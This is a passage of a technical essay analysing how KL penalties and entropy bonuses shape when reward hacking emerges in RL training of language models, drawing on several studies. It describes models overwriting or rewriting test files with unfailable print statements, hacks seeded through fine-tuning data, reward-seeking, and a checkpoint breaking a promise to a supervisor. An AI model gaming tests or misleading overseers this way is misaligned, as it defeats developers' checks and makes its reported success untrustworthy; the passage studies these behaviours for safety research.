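Gradient ascent on a model's weights is also slower on rare responses than the idealised update. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on scaling laws, derives how a strategy's probability $\pi$ changes under a KL penalty. The log-odds settle at the same value as in the idealised update, the reference log-odds plus the reward advantage divided by $\beta$, but they move at a speed proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$. This factor is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.000001 for a one-in-a-million strategy. If it also applies to the example, and each contest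 is a two-way choice with no penalty, the exploit needs about 35,000 times as long as the honest answer, not 41 times.

GRPO partly removes this obstacle. When one exploit finally appears in a group with 15 honest answers, standardising the rewards turns its extra 0.05 into an advantage of +3.87. I expect real onsets to look more like a long wait followed by fast growth than like the formula's smooth climb.

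Real onsets are therefore unlikely to follow the formula's exact schedule, but its log-odds form has some support. The developers behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrowed a similar equation from population genetics. In their version, a behaviour's log-odds change according to how many within-group standard deviations its reward sits above the alternatives. The matching equation for the reward itself is

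$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\,\eta\,\sigma_R$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the within-group standard deviation of the reward and $\kappa$ is a constant. After fitting $\kappa\eta$ on a single run, they predicted how much each reward component would gain across 318 runs, and the predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. With the same constant and measurements from before RL, they also predicted whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour, such as unnecessary markdown formatting. Such habits are common enough to measure at the start. A one-in-a-million exploit is not, so the method could miss exactly the exploits that take longest to appear.

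### Predicting the onset of hacking

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested whether a simulator could predict, before a run begins, when hacking will take over. The researchers collected 325 GRPO runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a `run_tests()` function without showing it, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own version that always passed. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the samples were hacks.

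The simulator tracks three kinds of response for each prompt: correct, hacking and other. It stores how far RL has moved the log-odds of the correct and hacking responses from their starting values. Leaving out a momentum term, this offset $\delta$ changes as

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1+\eta_t A_t)\,\delta_t + \eta_t b_t$$

The idealised update has the same form, with $A_t = -\beta$ and $b_t = g$. Deng and colleagues instead learn $A_t$ and $b_t$ from reference runs, and both depend on which responses the policy sampled, including responses to other prompts.

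The simulator was fitted on ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the median onset for eight training recipes on the larger one. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, has an error of exactly zero for both methods, probably because none of its runs reached the onset, in which case the evaluation records the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still about half that of the estimates from real runs.

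Some of the results fit the sampling delay. Hacking took over earlier when the policy sampled more responses per prompt, which gives a rare hack more chances to appear. But the starting hack rate predicted the onset poorly, and some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. Four prompt orderings chosen with the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones. Putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking, perhaps because it grouped the hard problems late in the run, where few correct solutions competed with the hacks.

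The runs had a KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.001$ by default and 0.01 in some. The eight test recipes varied the learning rate, prompt order and number of samples, so they give little evidence of the penalty's effect. The runs also don't show hacking after a long plateau, because they averaged 232 steps and onset was defined by the hack rate rather than the reward curve.

A successful hack also earned no more than a correct solution. In the idealised picture, the odds of a hack relative to a correct solution would have stayed at the reference value on each prompt, and hacks could have spread only by replacing failures. Their spread would therefore have depended heavily on how many problems the model could solve honestly.

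### Hacks that fade and return

Wu and Tang (2026) saw this directly in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems and gave the models write access to the test function. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3.

In roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new assertions. Training then made rewriting less common, and until about step 25 the models mostly tried to solve the problems but rarely succeeded. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that could not fail, and hacking dominated the rest of the run. The pattern appeared for both models in all five random seeds.

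Training had suppressed the version of the hack that earned nothing, but a working version remained, so the falling hack rate was not a sign of safety. A log that counts only "attempts to edit the tests" would combine these two responses, even though they earn different rewards and one is becoming rarer while the other is about to become more common.

To find out what drove the return to hacking, Wu and Tang made the problems easier. Phi-4-mini then kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which still solved fewer, went back to hacking. They also capped the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Lower caps brought the hacking back sooner in both models.

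These runs used $\beta = 0.001$. At that strength, even a one-in-a-million behaviour would incur a penalty of only 0.014 points, far less than the 3 points for passing the tests, so the penalty unsurprisingly failed to prevent the exploit from returning. The pause before the exploit returned was at most a short stall of about 15 steps at low reward, not a saturated plateau.

### A hack planted before RL

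Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers before RL, which can remove the sampling delay. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another. A model could solve the puzzle, change the puzzle or overwrite the test. The proxy reward checked whether the test passed, and the true reward checked the arithmetic against the original puzzle.

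About 16,000 solutions were collected from OpenAI's o4-mini, and the 15,599 that passed the test were kept. About 1.2% of those were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being prompted to hack. A model that hacked at the same rate would do so about once in 83 responses, often enough for RL to find the hack immediately.

Of eight models that went straight to RL, only two learned to hack. After fine-tuning on the contaminated solutions, several of the others learned to hack within 100 RL steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on 96% of problems in the final evaluation, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning.

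A second experiment held the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Hacking began sooner when the share of hacks was larger. Prohibitions in the prompt seem to have the opposite effect. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that telling models not to use known test bypasses delayed and reduced hacking over 500 steps of RL but did not prevent it. One would expect both results if the intervention changes the hack's starting log-odds but not its reward.

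Khalifa and colleagues list no KL coefficient among their training settings, so their runs can't be counted as evidence about the penalty. They report that hacking began as the true reward levelled off in two models and as it fell in two others. The proxy reward was still climbing, so this was not a plateau in the sense used here.

None of these three sets of experiments reproduces the case in the table, where an exploit appears thousands of steps after the proxy reward has saturated. They support parts of the explanation, especially the roles of the starting rate and scarce honest reward, but on much shorter timescales.

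One result also conflicts with the idealised update. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked and reached a true reward of about 0.78, so it could evidently learn to solve most of the puzzles. A hack and a correct solution earned the same proxy reward, so the idealised update would have kept the odds between them fixed on each prompt. Hacks would then probably have stayed in the minority on those puzzles, but with the hacks left in the data, they reached 96%. The discrepancy may arise because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt can change the odds on others.

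### Prompts that share weights

The idealised update treats each prompt separately. Li and colleagues studied what changes when prompts share weights, using their tiny transformer and its 64 multiplication problems. They varied the fraction of problems that accept a given wrong answer, which they call the answer's universality, $u$, while keeping the number of accepted wrong answers per problem fixed.

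Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer equally often on ten prompts, and three of them accept it. If the pass rate is 20% everywhere, the answer's advantage is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ where the verifier accepts it and $-0.2$ where the verifier rejects it. With shared weights, all ten updates affect the same answer:

$$3\times 0.8 - 7\times 0.2 = +1.0$$

Training makes the answer more likely. Once the pass rate reaches 60%, the sum becomes $3\times 0.4 - 7\times 0.6 = -3.0$, and training makes the answer less likely, even on the prompts that accept it. In general, the sum has the same sign as $u$ minus the pass rate. Li and colleagues derive this rule under simplifying assumptions that don't hold for their own models, and they present it as a guide to direction, not a prediction of the final hack rate.

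The rule suggests that what happens to an exploit as the reward approaches a plateau depends on how many prompts it works on. If it works on only some, training on the other prompts discourages it more strongly as the pass rate rises, but if it works on all of them, there is no such pressure against it.

The measurements mostly agree. Before RL, hacks made up 12.8% of accepted answers. After RL without a KL penalty, that share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one problem (the narrow case) and rose to 16.0% when the same wrong answer passed on all 64 (the universal case). True accuracy was 0.974 in the narrow case and 0.840 in the universal case. The universal result varied widely, with final hack rates between 2% and 56% across ten seeds. The contrast was much larger with sampled GRPO, where the hack rate fell by 10 percentage points in the narrow case and rose by 66 in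 the universal case.

To test whether sharing was responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the transformer, and the dependence on universality disappeared. But the learning rate still mattered. At the two largest rates they tried with the Adam optimizer, training amplified even the narrow hacks.

The KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference odds, whichever way sharing has moved it. With the narrow hacks, this undid the suppression that sharing had provided, which helps explain why setting $\beta$ to 0.3 reduced accuracy. A penalty should be more useful against a universal exploit, where the reference has better odds than training would reach without the penalty.

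Overwriting a test file works on almost any problem, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is one reason hacking grew so much in Countdown-Code. They have not tested the idea on a full-sized language model. The hacks in their own experiments were two-digit strings they planted through supervised training, whereas a real exploit is a method that takes a different form on each prompt.

They also compared two repairs to a verifier that each removed the same number of errors. Removing the wrong answer that the verifier accepted everywhere gave a true accuracy of 0.987, while removing scattered errors gave 0.909. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. Counting the verifier's errors before training would not have distinguished the two repairs.

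### Traits that strengthen as training continues

The most widely applicable strategy might be to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that considers hardcoding the test answers but decides against it because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward but not hacking. On a reward curve, it looks the same as a model that never considered cheating. If the two also write the same responses, neither the KL penalty nor the entropy bonus distinguishes between them.

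Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such models apart. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on synthetic documents describing opposite grader preferences, then measured how differently the copies behaved. They applied this method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

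In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap due to beliefs about the grader had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, sensitivity to the grader's preferences also tended to rise during RL, while sensitivity to other authorities changed comparatively little.

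This is evidence that a trait can strengthen with more RL, but it does not link the change to a reward plateau or a particular KL setting. The effect may also not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect.

A trait can become more common even if the reward does not measure it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate a trait's change to its covariance with reproductive success. In a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits that correlated with reward became more common under GRPO, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. This pressure should stop on a fully saturated plateau, because a reward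 that does not vary has no covariance with any trait, but it can continue if rewards still differ within some groups.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team reports verifying it across several RL pipelines and models. A toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that variety in the training is one thing that strengthens reward-seeking, and that with enough variety, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out very rare.

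Under the idealised update, the variety of training environments could affect which strategy surfaces first. Suppose a local trick works in only one environment and starts with a probability of 1%, while a general strategy works in every environment and starts at one in a million. Each gains 0.001 in log-odds per training step in an environment where it works. The general strategy needs 13,800 steps to reach even odds. The local trick needs 4,600 steps if there is one environment, 9,200 if there are two and 46,000 if there are ten. With ten environments, the general strategy therefore reaches even odds first. By then, the reward curve could have flattened long before, if it depends mainly on ordinary competence.

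## What an entropy bonus does once reward is flat

An exploit spreads only after the policy has sampled it, so the variety of the samples affects when the exploit first appears. The entropy bonus rewards that variety directly. Runs that follow DAPO have no KL penalty, so once reward saturates, the entropy bonus can be the only term that still changes the policy.

### An optimum with no reference in it

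With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is $\mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha H(\pi)$. The rearrangement that produced the tilted reference policy now gives

$$J(\pi) = \alpha\log Z - \alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives this optimum. It is the tilted reference policy with the reference probabilities removed. The odds between two responses are $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\alpha}$, so two responses with equal reward end up equally likely, however rare one of them was before RL.

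In the earlier example, the honest answer scored 1, the exploit scored 1.05, and the reference odds against the exploit were 200,000 to 1. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$, those odds limit the exploit to 0.07% of responses. Under an entropy bonus with $\alpha = 0.01$, the reference odds have no effect, and the extra 0.05 of reward makes the exploit $e^5$, or 148, times as likely as the honest answer.

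This comparison treats each kind of answer as a single response, but many different texts can be the same kind of answer. If $N$ texts all earn reward $r$, their total probability is proportional to

$$N e^{r/\alpha} = e^{(r + \alpha\log N)/\alpha}$$

With an entropy bonus of coefficient $\alpha$, $N$ responses that each earn reward $r$ together behave like one response with a reward of $r + \alpha\log N$. Suppose an exploit overwrites the tests and then passes whatever the next 50 tokens are. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\log N = 50\log 100{,}000 \approx 576$, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ this adds 5.8 to the exploit's effective reward. A program that actually solves the task has far fewer passing variants, because most random changes break it. The optimal policy therefore favours exploits that pass almost regardless of their content.

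Wrong answers can vary even more. There are about $e^{11{,}500}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ a policy that samples uniformly from them gets an entropy bonus of 115 points of reward. For long responses, the policy that exactly maximizes reward plus the entropy bonus therefore produces mostly gibberish.

### Pulling every pair of responses toward even odds

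If the run also has a KL penalty, which contains an entropy bonus of its own, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\; e^{r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Compared with the KL penalty alone, the entropy bonus multiplies the log-odds between any two responses by $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. This moves every pair toward even odds without changing which response is more common. At $\beta = 0.01$, adding $\alpha = 0.01$ raises the exploit's share from 0.07% to 2.7%. At $\beta = 0.001$, the same bonus lowers the exploit's share from nearly 100% to 97%, and the honest answer gets the other 3%.

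The idealised update from the previous section shows the timing. With a step size of 0.05, and each kind of answer again treated as a single response:

| Regularizers | Exploit overtakes the honest answer | Exploit's final share |
|---|---|---|
| None | step 4,900 | 100% |
| $\alpha = 0.01$ | step 2,500 | 99.3% |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | never | 0.07% |
| $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.01$ | never | 2.7% |

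The bonus makes a rare exploit more likely to be sampled, which halves the time it needs to take over. Even if the exploit only earns the same reward as the honest answer, an entropy bonus of 0.01 raises its odds to 1 to 89 after 2,000 steps, whereas without a regularizer they stay at 1 to 200,000. With 512 samples per step, the exploit goes from appearing once every 390 steps to about six times per step.

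The bonus also keeps the policy from concentrating as quickly on any one response, including an exploit that already has most of the probability. In the table's second row, the honest answer keeps 0.7% of the probability, or three or four samples in 512. If the developers repair the reward, training can reinforce those samples. Without a bonus, the honest answer's probability falls to one in 360,000 by step 10,000, so it appears only about once every 700 steps.

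How directly an entropy bonus affects responses that the policy has not sampled depends on whether the code adds it to the loss or to the reward. A bonus in the loss usually uses the whole next-token distribution, so it can raise the probability of a token that no sample contained, whereas a bonus in the reward acts only on the sampled responses.

### What the bonus counteracts

Without a bonus, entropy often collapses early. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. The average entropy per token started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and then settled near zero.

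Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, explain the fall in entropy token by token. Rewarding a token that was already likely concentrates the distribution, while rewarding an unlikely one spreads it out. Penalizing a token has the opposite effect. Most sampled tokens are likely ones, so reinforcing correct responses mostly lowers entropy. Entropy collapsed quickly when they trained only on correct responses and stayed high when they trained only on incorrect ones.

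A policy learns very little once its entropy has collapsed. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that for a policy with a separate logit for every token in every context, the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the policy's entropy. The proof does not depend on which responses the reward favours, so the bound should also hold after the reward is repaired. A policy that has collapsed onto an exploit would then have little gradient for leaving it, though GRPO can partly offset this when it divides by a small standard deviation. Collapse also keeps the policy from finding new exploits, so an entropy bonus that prevents collapse makes it easier both to leave an old exploit and to find a new one.

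The bonus also affects how much probability the policy assigns to incorrect responses. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. Entropy coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 weakened this effect, and a coefficient of −0.001, which penalises entropy, strengthened it.

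### When the bonus outweighs the task

Suppose the code sums entropy over tokens. With $\alpha = 0.005$, one extra nat per token over a 2,000-token response adds

$$0.005 \times 1 \times 2{,}000 = 10$$

to an objective in which the task reward is at most 1. Averaging over tokens reduces the 10 to 0.005. However, GRPO code often averages the task term over tokens as well. The two divisions by length then cancel when the terms are compared, and the bonus again counts as a sum against the response's advantage.

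Shen bounds how far an entropy-regularized policy can fall short of the best possible reward. Part of the bound is a bias that remains even after perfect optimisation:

$$\alpha\,(T\log V - \log M)$$

Here $T$ is the maximum length, $V$ the vocabulary size and $M$ the number of optimal responses. With 2,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and $\alpha = 0.005$, the first part of the bound is 115, which is too loose to be informative for a reward between 0 and 1. The bias shrinks as the number of optimal responses grows. In a synthetic task with 100,000 actions, a bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when only 1 or 5 were. Optimality is defined by the reward used in training, so a large family of exploits that earn the maximum reward would also count as optimal responses.

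Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, saw the bonus dominate training when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty. At $\alpha = 0.001$ the bonus had no dramatic effect, but at $\alpha = 0.005$ entropy exploded at step 40. In the example they examined, the first token's distribution had become almost uniform over the vocabulary, entropy was high at nearly every position, and the text was meaningless.

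They blame the large vocabulary and the length of the responses. A small calculation shows why both matter. When the model is certain of the next token, moving 1% of the probability to one sensible alternative raises entropy by 0.056 nats. Spreading that 1% evenly over 100,000 junk tokens raises it by 0.171 nats, three times as much. If every token in a 2,000-token response carries a 1% risk of junk, only about two responses in a billion contain no junk. Yet the bonus summed over the response at $\alpha = 0.005$ is 1.7, more than the whole task reward.

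The published equations make this explosion harder to explain, because they average the bonus over tokens but sum the task term. If training followed those equations, a bonus with a coefficient of 0.005 could add at most about 0.06 per response. However, the training code may have scaled the two terms the same way.

Tied rewards probably make an entropy explosion harder to reverse. When every sample in a group is correct, the reward term is zero and doesn't stop the bonus from flattening the distribution. Once some samples fail, the reward term counteracts the flattening. But if the distribution becomes so flat that every sample fails, the rewards tie again and the reward term returns to zero, so it no longer counteracts the bonus.

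Entropy can also explode late in a run. Xu and colleagues used a fixed coefficient of 0.01 on the same base model, and entropy and response length grew out of control only after about 400 steps. Their coefficient was twice the one that failed at step 40 for Jiang and colleagues, so a value that is safe in one run may not be safe in another. One difference is that Jiang and colleagues had raised GRPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which Jin and colleagues found can increase entropy by itself.

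With the entropy bonus, Xu and colleagues' best saved checkpoint averaged 47.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for GRPO. But the extra entropy did not produce more useful variety. Given 32 attempts per problem, the model trained with the bonus solved fewer problems than GRPO on all four benchmarks they tested this way, including 50.1% against 59.8% on AIME 2024. The 50.1% needs some caution, because the model's reported AIME 2024 score falls from 46.9% at 8 attempts to 43.9% at 16, and extra attempts can't reduce the number of problems solved.

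Verma ran into both collapse and explosion with a search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two.

### Bonuses with a narrower scope and a target

Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, changes the entropy bonus in three ways. It computes entropy over only the most probable tokens at each position, and it applies the bonus only at the positions where that entropy is highest. It also replaces the reward for higher entropy with a penalty on the squared distance from the entropy measured at the start of training, so the term pushes entropy down when it rises above that starting value.

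The target mattered most. Without it, entropy rose too far even at a coefficient of 0.0001, and average accuracy fell from 46.1% to 30.6%. With the target but neither restriction, accuracy was 43.6%.

AEnt, Shen's method, leaves the least likely tokens out of the entropy calculation (the bottom third in one setting and the bottom quarter in another) and renormalises the rest. It raises the coefficient when entropy falls below a chosen range and lowers it when entropy rises above that range. For the smaller of the two training sets, the range was 0.15 to 0.24, and the coefficient could vary between 0.0006 and 0.009.

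Average accuracy over the mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was:

| Setting | No bonus | Plain bonus | Modified bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Shen, DeepSeek-R1-distilled-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |

In Shen's training curves for the smaller training set, GRPO's entropy was almost zero after about 175 steps, and entropy under the plain bonus began to fluctuate wildly. Test scores for both methods levelled off at about the same time, while AEnt's kept rising. In a separate comparison, entropy rose sharply partway through training with a constant coefficient, and the model produced longer responses with repeated reasoning but no better scores.

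Jin and colleagues tested a simpler rule, which switches the bonus on only when entropy is below its starting value. With this rule, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving while entropy stayed close to that value. Without it, accuracy rose quickly, levelled off early and stayed lower. More exploration can therefore end at least some reward plateaus.

These studies measured accuracy on mathematics problems with checkable answers, not exploitation. Restricting the bonus to likely tokens stops it from pushing the model toward gibberish, but a fluent exploit also consists of likely tokens. I expect the restricted bonuses to delay exploits that need a very unusual token and to do little against the others.

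### The case for entropy as protection against a wrong reward

Researchers in robotics and control have long regarded entropy as a source of robustness. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the entropy-regularized objective equals the policy's reward under the worst change from a certain set.

Up to a constant, this is the earlier guarantee for the KL penalty, with a uniform reference. For one prompt with $N$ possible responses, every allowed change leaves the policy with a reward of at least

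$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \alpha\log N$$

The largest cut to any one response's reward is $\alpha\log N$. In a small control problem with ten possible actions and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is 0.23, so the guaranteed reward is at most 0.23 below the original, which is a useful bound.

For 2,000-token responses, $\log N$ is about 23,000. At $\alpha = 0.001$ the allowed cut is 23, which is more than enough to cover an exploit whose score should fall from 1.05 to 0. But a policy that always exploits and has an entropy of 0.3 nats per token has a guaranteed reward of $1.05 + 0.6 - 23.0$, or about −21. The true reward is never below zero, so this guarantee is correct but adds no information.

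Eysenbach and Levine also trained agents to push a puck to a goal with a robot arm, then added an obstacle. The agent trained without an entropy bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The agent trained with the bonus had learned many routes, some of which still worked. In a peg-insertion task, only the agent trained with the bonus succeeded when an adversary moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimetres. The benefit appeared only when the bonus's coefficient was fairly large.

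They tested agents under altered rewards on four control tasks, and only the agents trained with the entropy bonus did well under the worst allowed reward. That result is nearly true by definition, because the worst allowed reward is the original reward minus $\log\pi$, and those agents were trained to maximise its average.

The puck example does not transfer easily to reward hacking. All the routes reached the goal during training, and the environment changed afterwards. With a flawed verifier, the reward is already wrong during training, so the extra variety includes responses that only that verifier accepts. Variety still works as a hedge if responses that exploit the verifier and responses that don't earn similar scores, because the policy then keeps some of each.

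### An entropy bonus in place of a KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty when training against a learned reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries of up to 53 tokens, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge these against reference summaries. They included the bonus in the reward and divided it by response length so that longer summaries would not get a larger bonus. They tried six bonus coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5.

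| Model | Learning rate | Runs with an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | $10^{-6}$ | over-optimised at every coefficient |
| 1B | $10^{-7}$ | stable and better than the starting model |
| 2.8B | $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$ | over-optimised at every coefficient, no better than the starting model |
| 6.9B | $10^{-6}$ | over-optimised |
| 6.9B | $10^{-7}$ | stable |

"Over-optimised" means that training against the reward model had made the summaries worse. Runs with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ stayed stable at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Even the stable runs are no evidence that the bonus helped, since the 1B model did about as well at $10^{-7}$ with a coefficient of zero.

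Entropy rose in the over-optimised runs and fell in the stable ones. If high entropy protected the policy, one would expect the opposite, although this does not establish which caused which. The KL between successive policies also kept growing with the entropy bonus, while it stayed bounded with the KL penalty. Much tighter clipping, down to 0.0001, did not stop the growth in the 2.8B model. Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that the KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus is $-\alpha\log\pi(y)$, which grows as a response becomes less likely, so it does not pull the policy back.

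They then reversed the sign to penalise entropy. At $10^{-6}$, where the bonus had failed, the 1B model trained stably with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and 0.05 was competitive with the KL penalty. This is the best evidence in the paper that the bonus itself did harm. At 2.8B, however, the reversed term also failed, with small coefficients stalling learning and larger ones leading to over-optimisation. The missing reference may therefore matter more than the sign at that size.

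The entropy bonus was tested at a lower strength than the KL penalty. Only the bonus was divided by length, so for a 53-token summary its largest coefficient was 0.009 per nat, compared with 0.05 for the KL penalty. A stronger bonus would probably not have helped, given the direction in which it pushes the policy. Each setting also had only one random seed, so the middle-sized model may have been the least stable partly by chance. The experiments cover one task and one family of fairly old models.

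Low entropy does not prevent reward exploitation either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares models first trained on fixed preference data with different strengths of KL regularization, then trained online against a learned reward on grade-school mathematics. The more strongly regularized models started online training with lower entropy and learned to exploit the reward faster. The proposed explanation is that their narrow outputs lay far from the reward model's training data, where its scores were uncertain. The theoretical argument that stronger regularization lowers entropy seems to get the direction wrong, because the entropy of a distribution proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ rises with the regularization strength $\beta$. The measurements may still hold, but they concern the models' starting entropy and don't show what an entropy bonus would have done later.

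## Experiments on whether the KL penalty stops or reverses reward hacking

In theory, a strong KL penalty prevents rare exploits from becoming common, while a weak one only delays this. Several groups have tested the penalty by varying $\beta$ and measuring the true reward. It prevented a collapse in quality in some runs, but in others policies hacked the reward at every strength tested.

### A simulated human as the true reward

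Researchers can measure exploitation only if they know the true reward, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

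As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for RL fits

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is back to zero, its starting value, at $d = e^{a/b}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, it peaks at 1.79 when the KL is 20 nats, falls to 1.40 at 60 nats and reaches zero at 148 nats.

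Without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Under the formula, the gain in gold score falls back to zero when $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. If the formula holds that far, a run whose gold score peaks at step 1,000 loses the whole gain by about step 2,700.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues also varied $\beta$ for one pairing, a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score at a given KL was the same for every $\beta$. The penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so they compare it to early stopping. In the example, a penalty that holds the policy at 20 nats keeps the whole gain, while one that holds it at 60 nats leaves the gold score 22% below its peak, and further training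 doesn't restore it. Developers could get the same gold score by saving a checkpoint from an unpenalised run, but either way they need some measure of true reward to know where to stop.

The proxy score, however, was higher at a given KL with the penalty than without it. This fits the theory, because the tilted reference policy has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL. The gold reward was no higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

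Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their optimizer, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the drift from the starting model even in runs without a KL penalty ($\beta = 0$).

A KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Best-of-$n$ selection improved the gold score and over-optimised the proxy at a far smaller KL than RL did. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the rise and fall in gold score also appears in methods that optimise a policy directly, without a reward model.

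Some methods can do better than the KL penalty at a similar KL. In the $\beta$ sweep from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stronger penalties reduced exploration. The paper's own method, SignCert-PO, suppresses only the updates for which the reward model is unreliable, which the KL penalty can't do. SignCert-PO reached the comparison's highest peak gold score at a moderate KL.

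### A sweep in which every policy hacked

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the gold-model design with newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, which scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, then used the smaller judges' scores as the reward for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

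The first judges gave a score without reasoning first. Policies trained against them earned close to the maximum score from these judges, while their gold scores collapsed. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though with larger judges the hacking generally started later and the gold score reached a higher peak.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty would help, using the largest of these judges and a Llama-3.1-8B policy, with $\beta$ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They report similar hacking at every value. This is less surprising given that GRPO standardises rewards. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million exploit, $\beta$ had to exceed about 0.16 under standardised rewards to keep the exploit in a minority of responses, and every value they tested was below that.

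One sentence in the paper's account of the sweep looks reversed. It reports high scores from the training judge when $\beta$ was larger than 0.01, but a weaker penalty would be expected to allow higher scores. If the strongest penalties did hold the training score down, it would be harder to call a falling gold score at those settings hacking.

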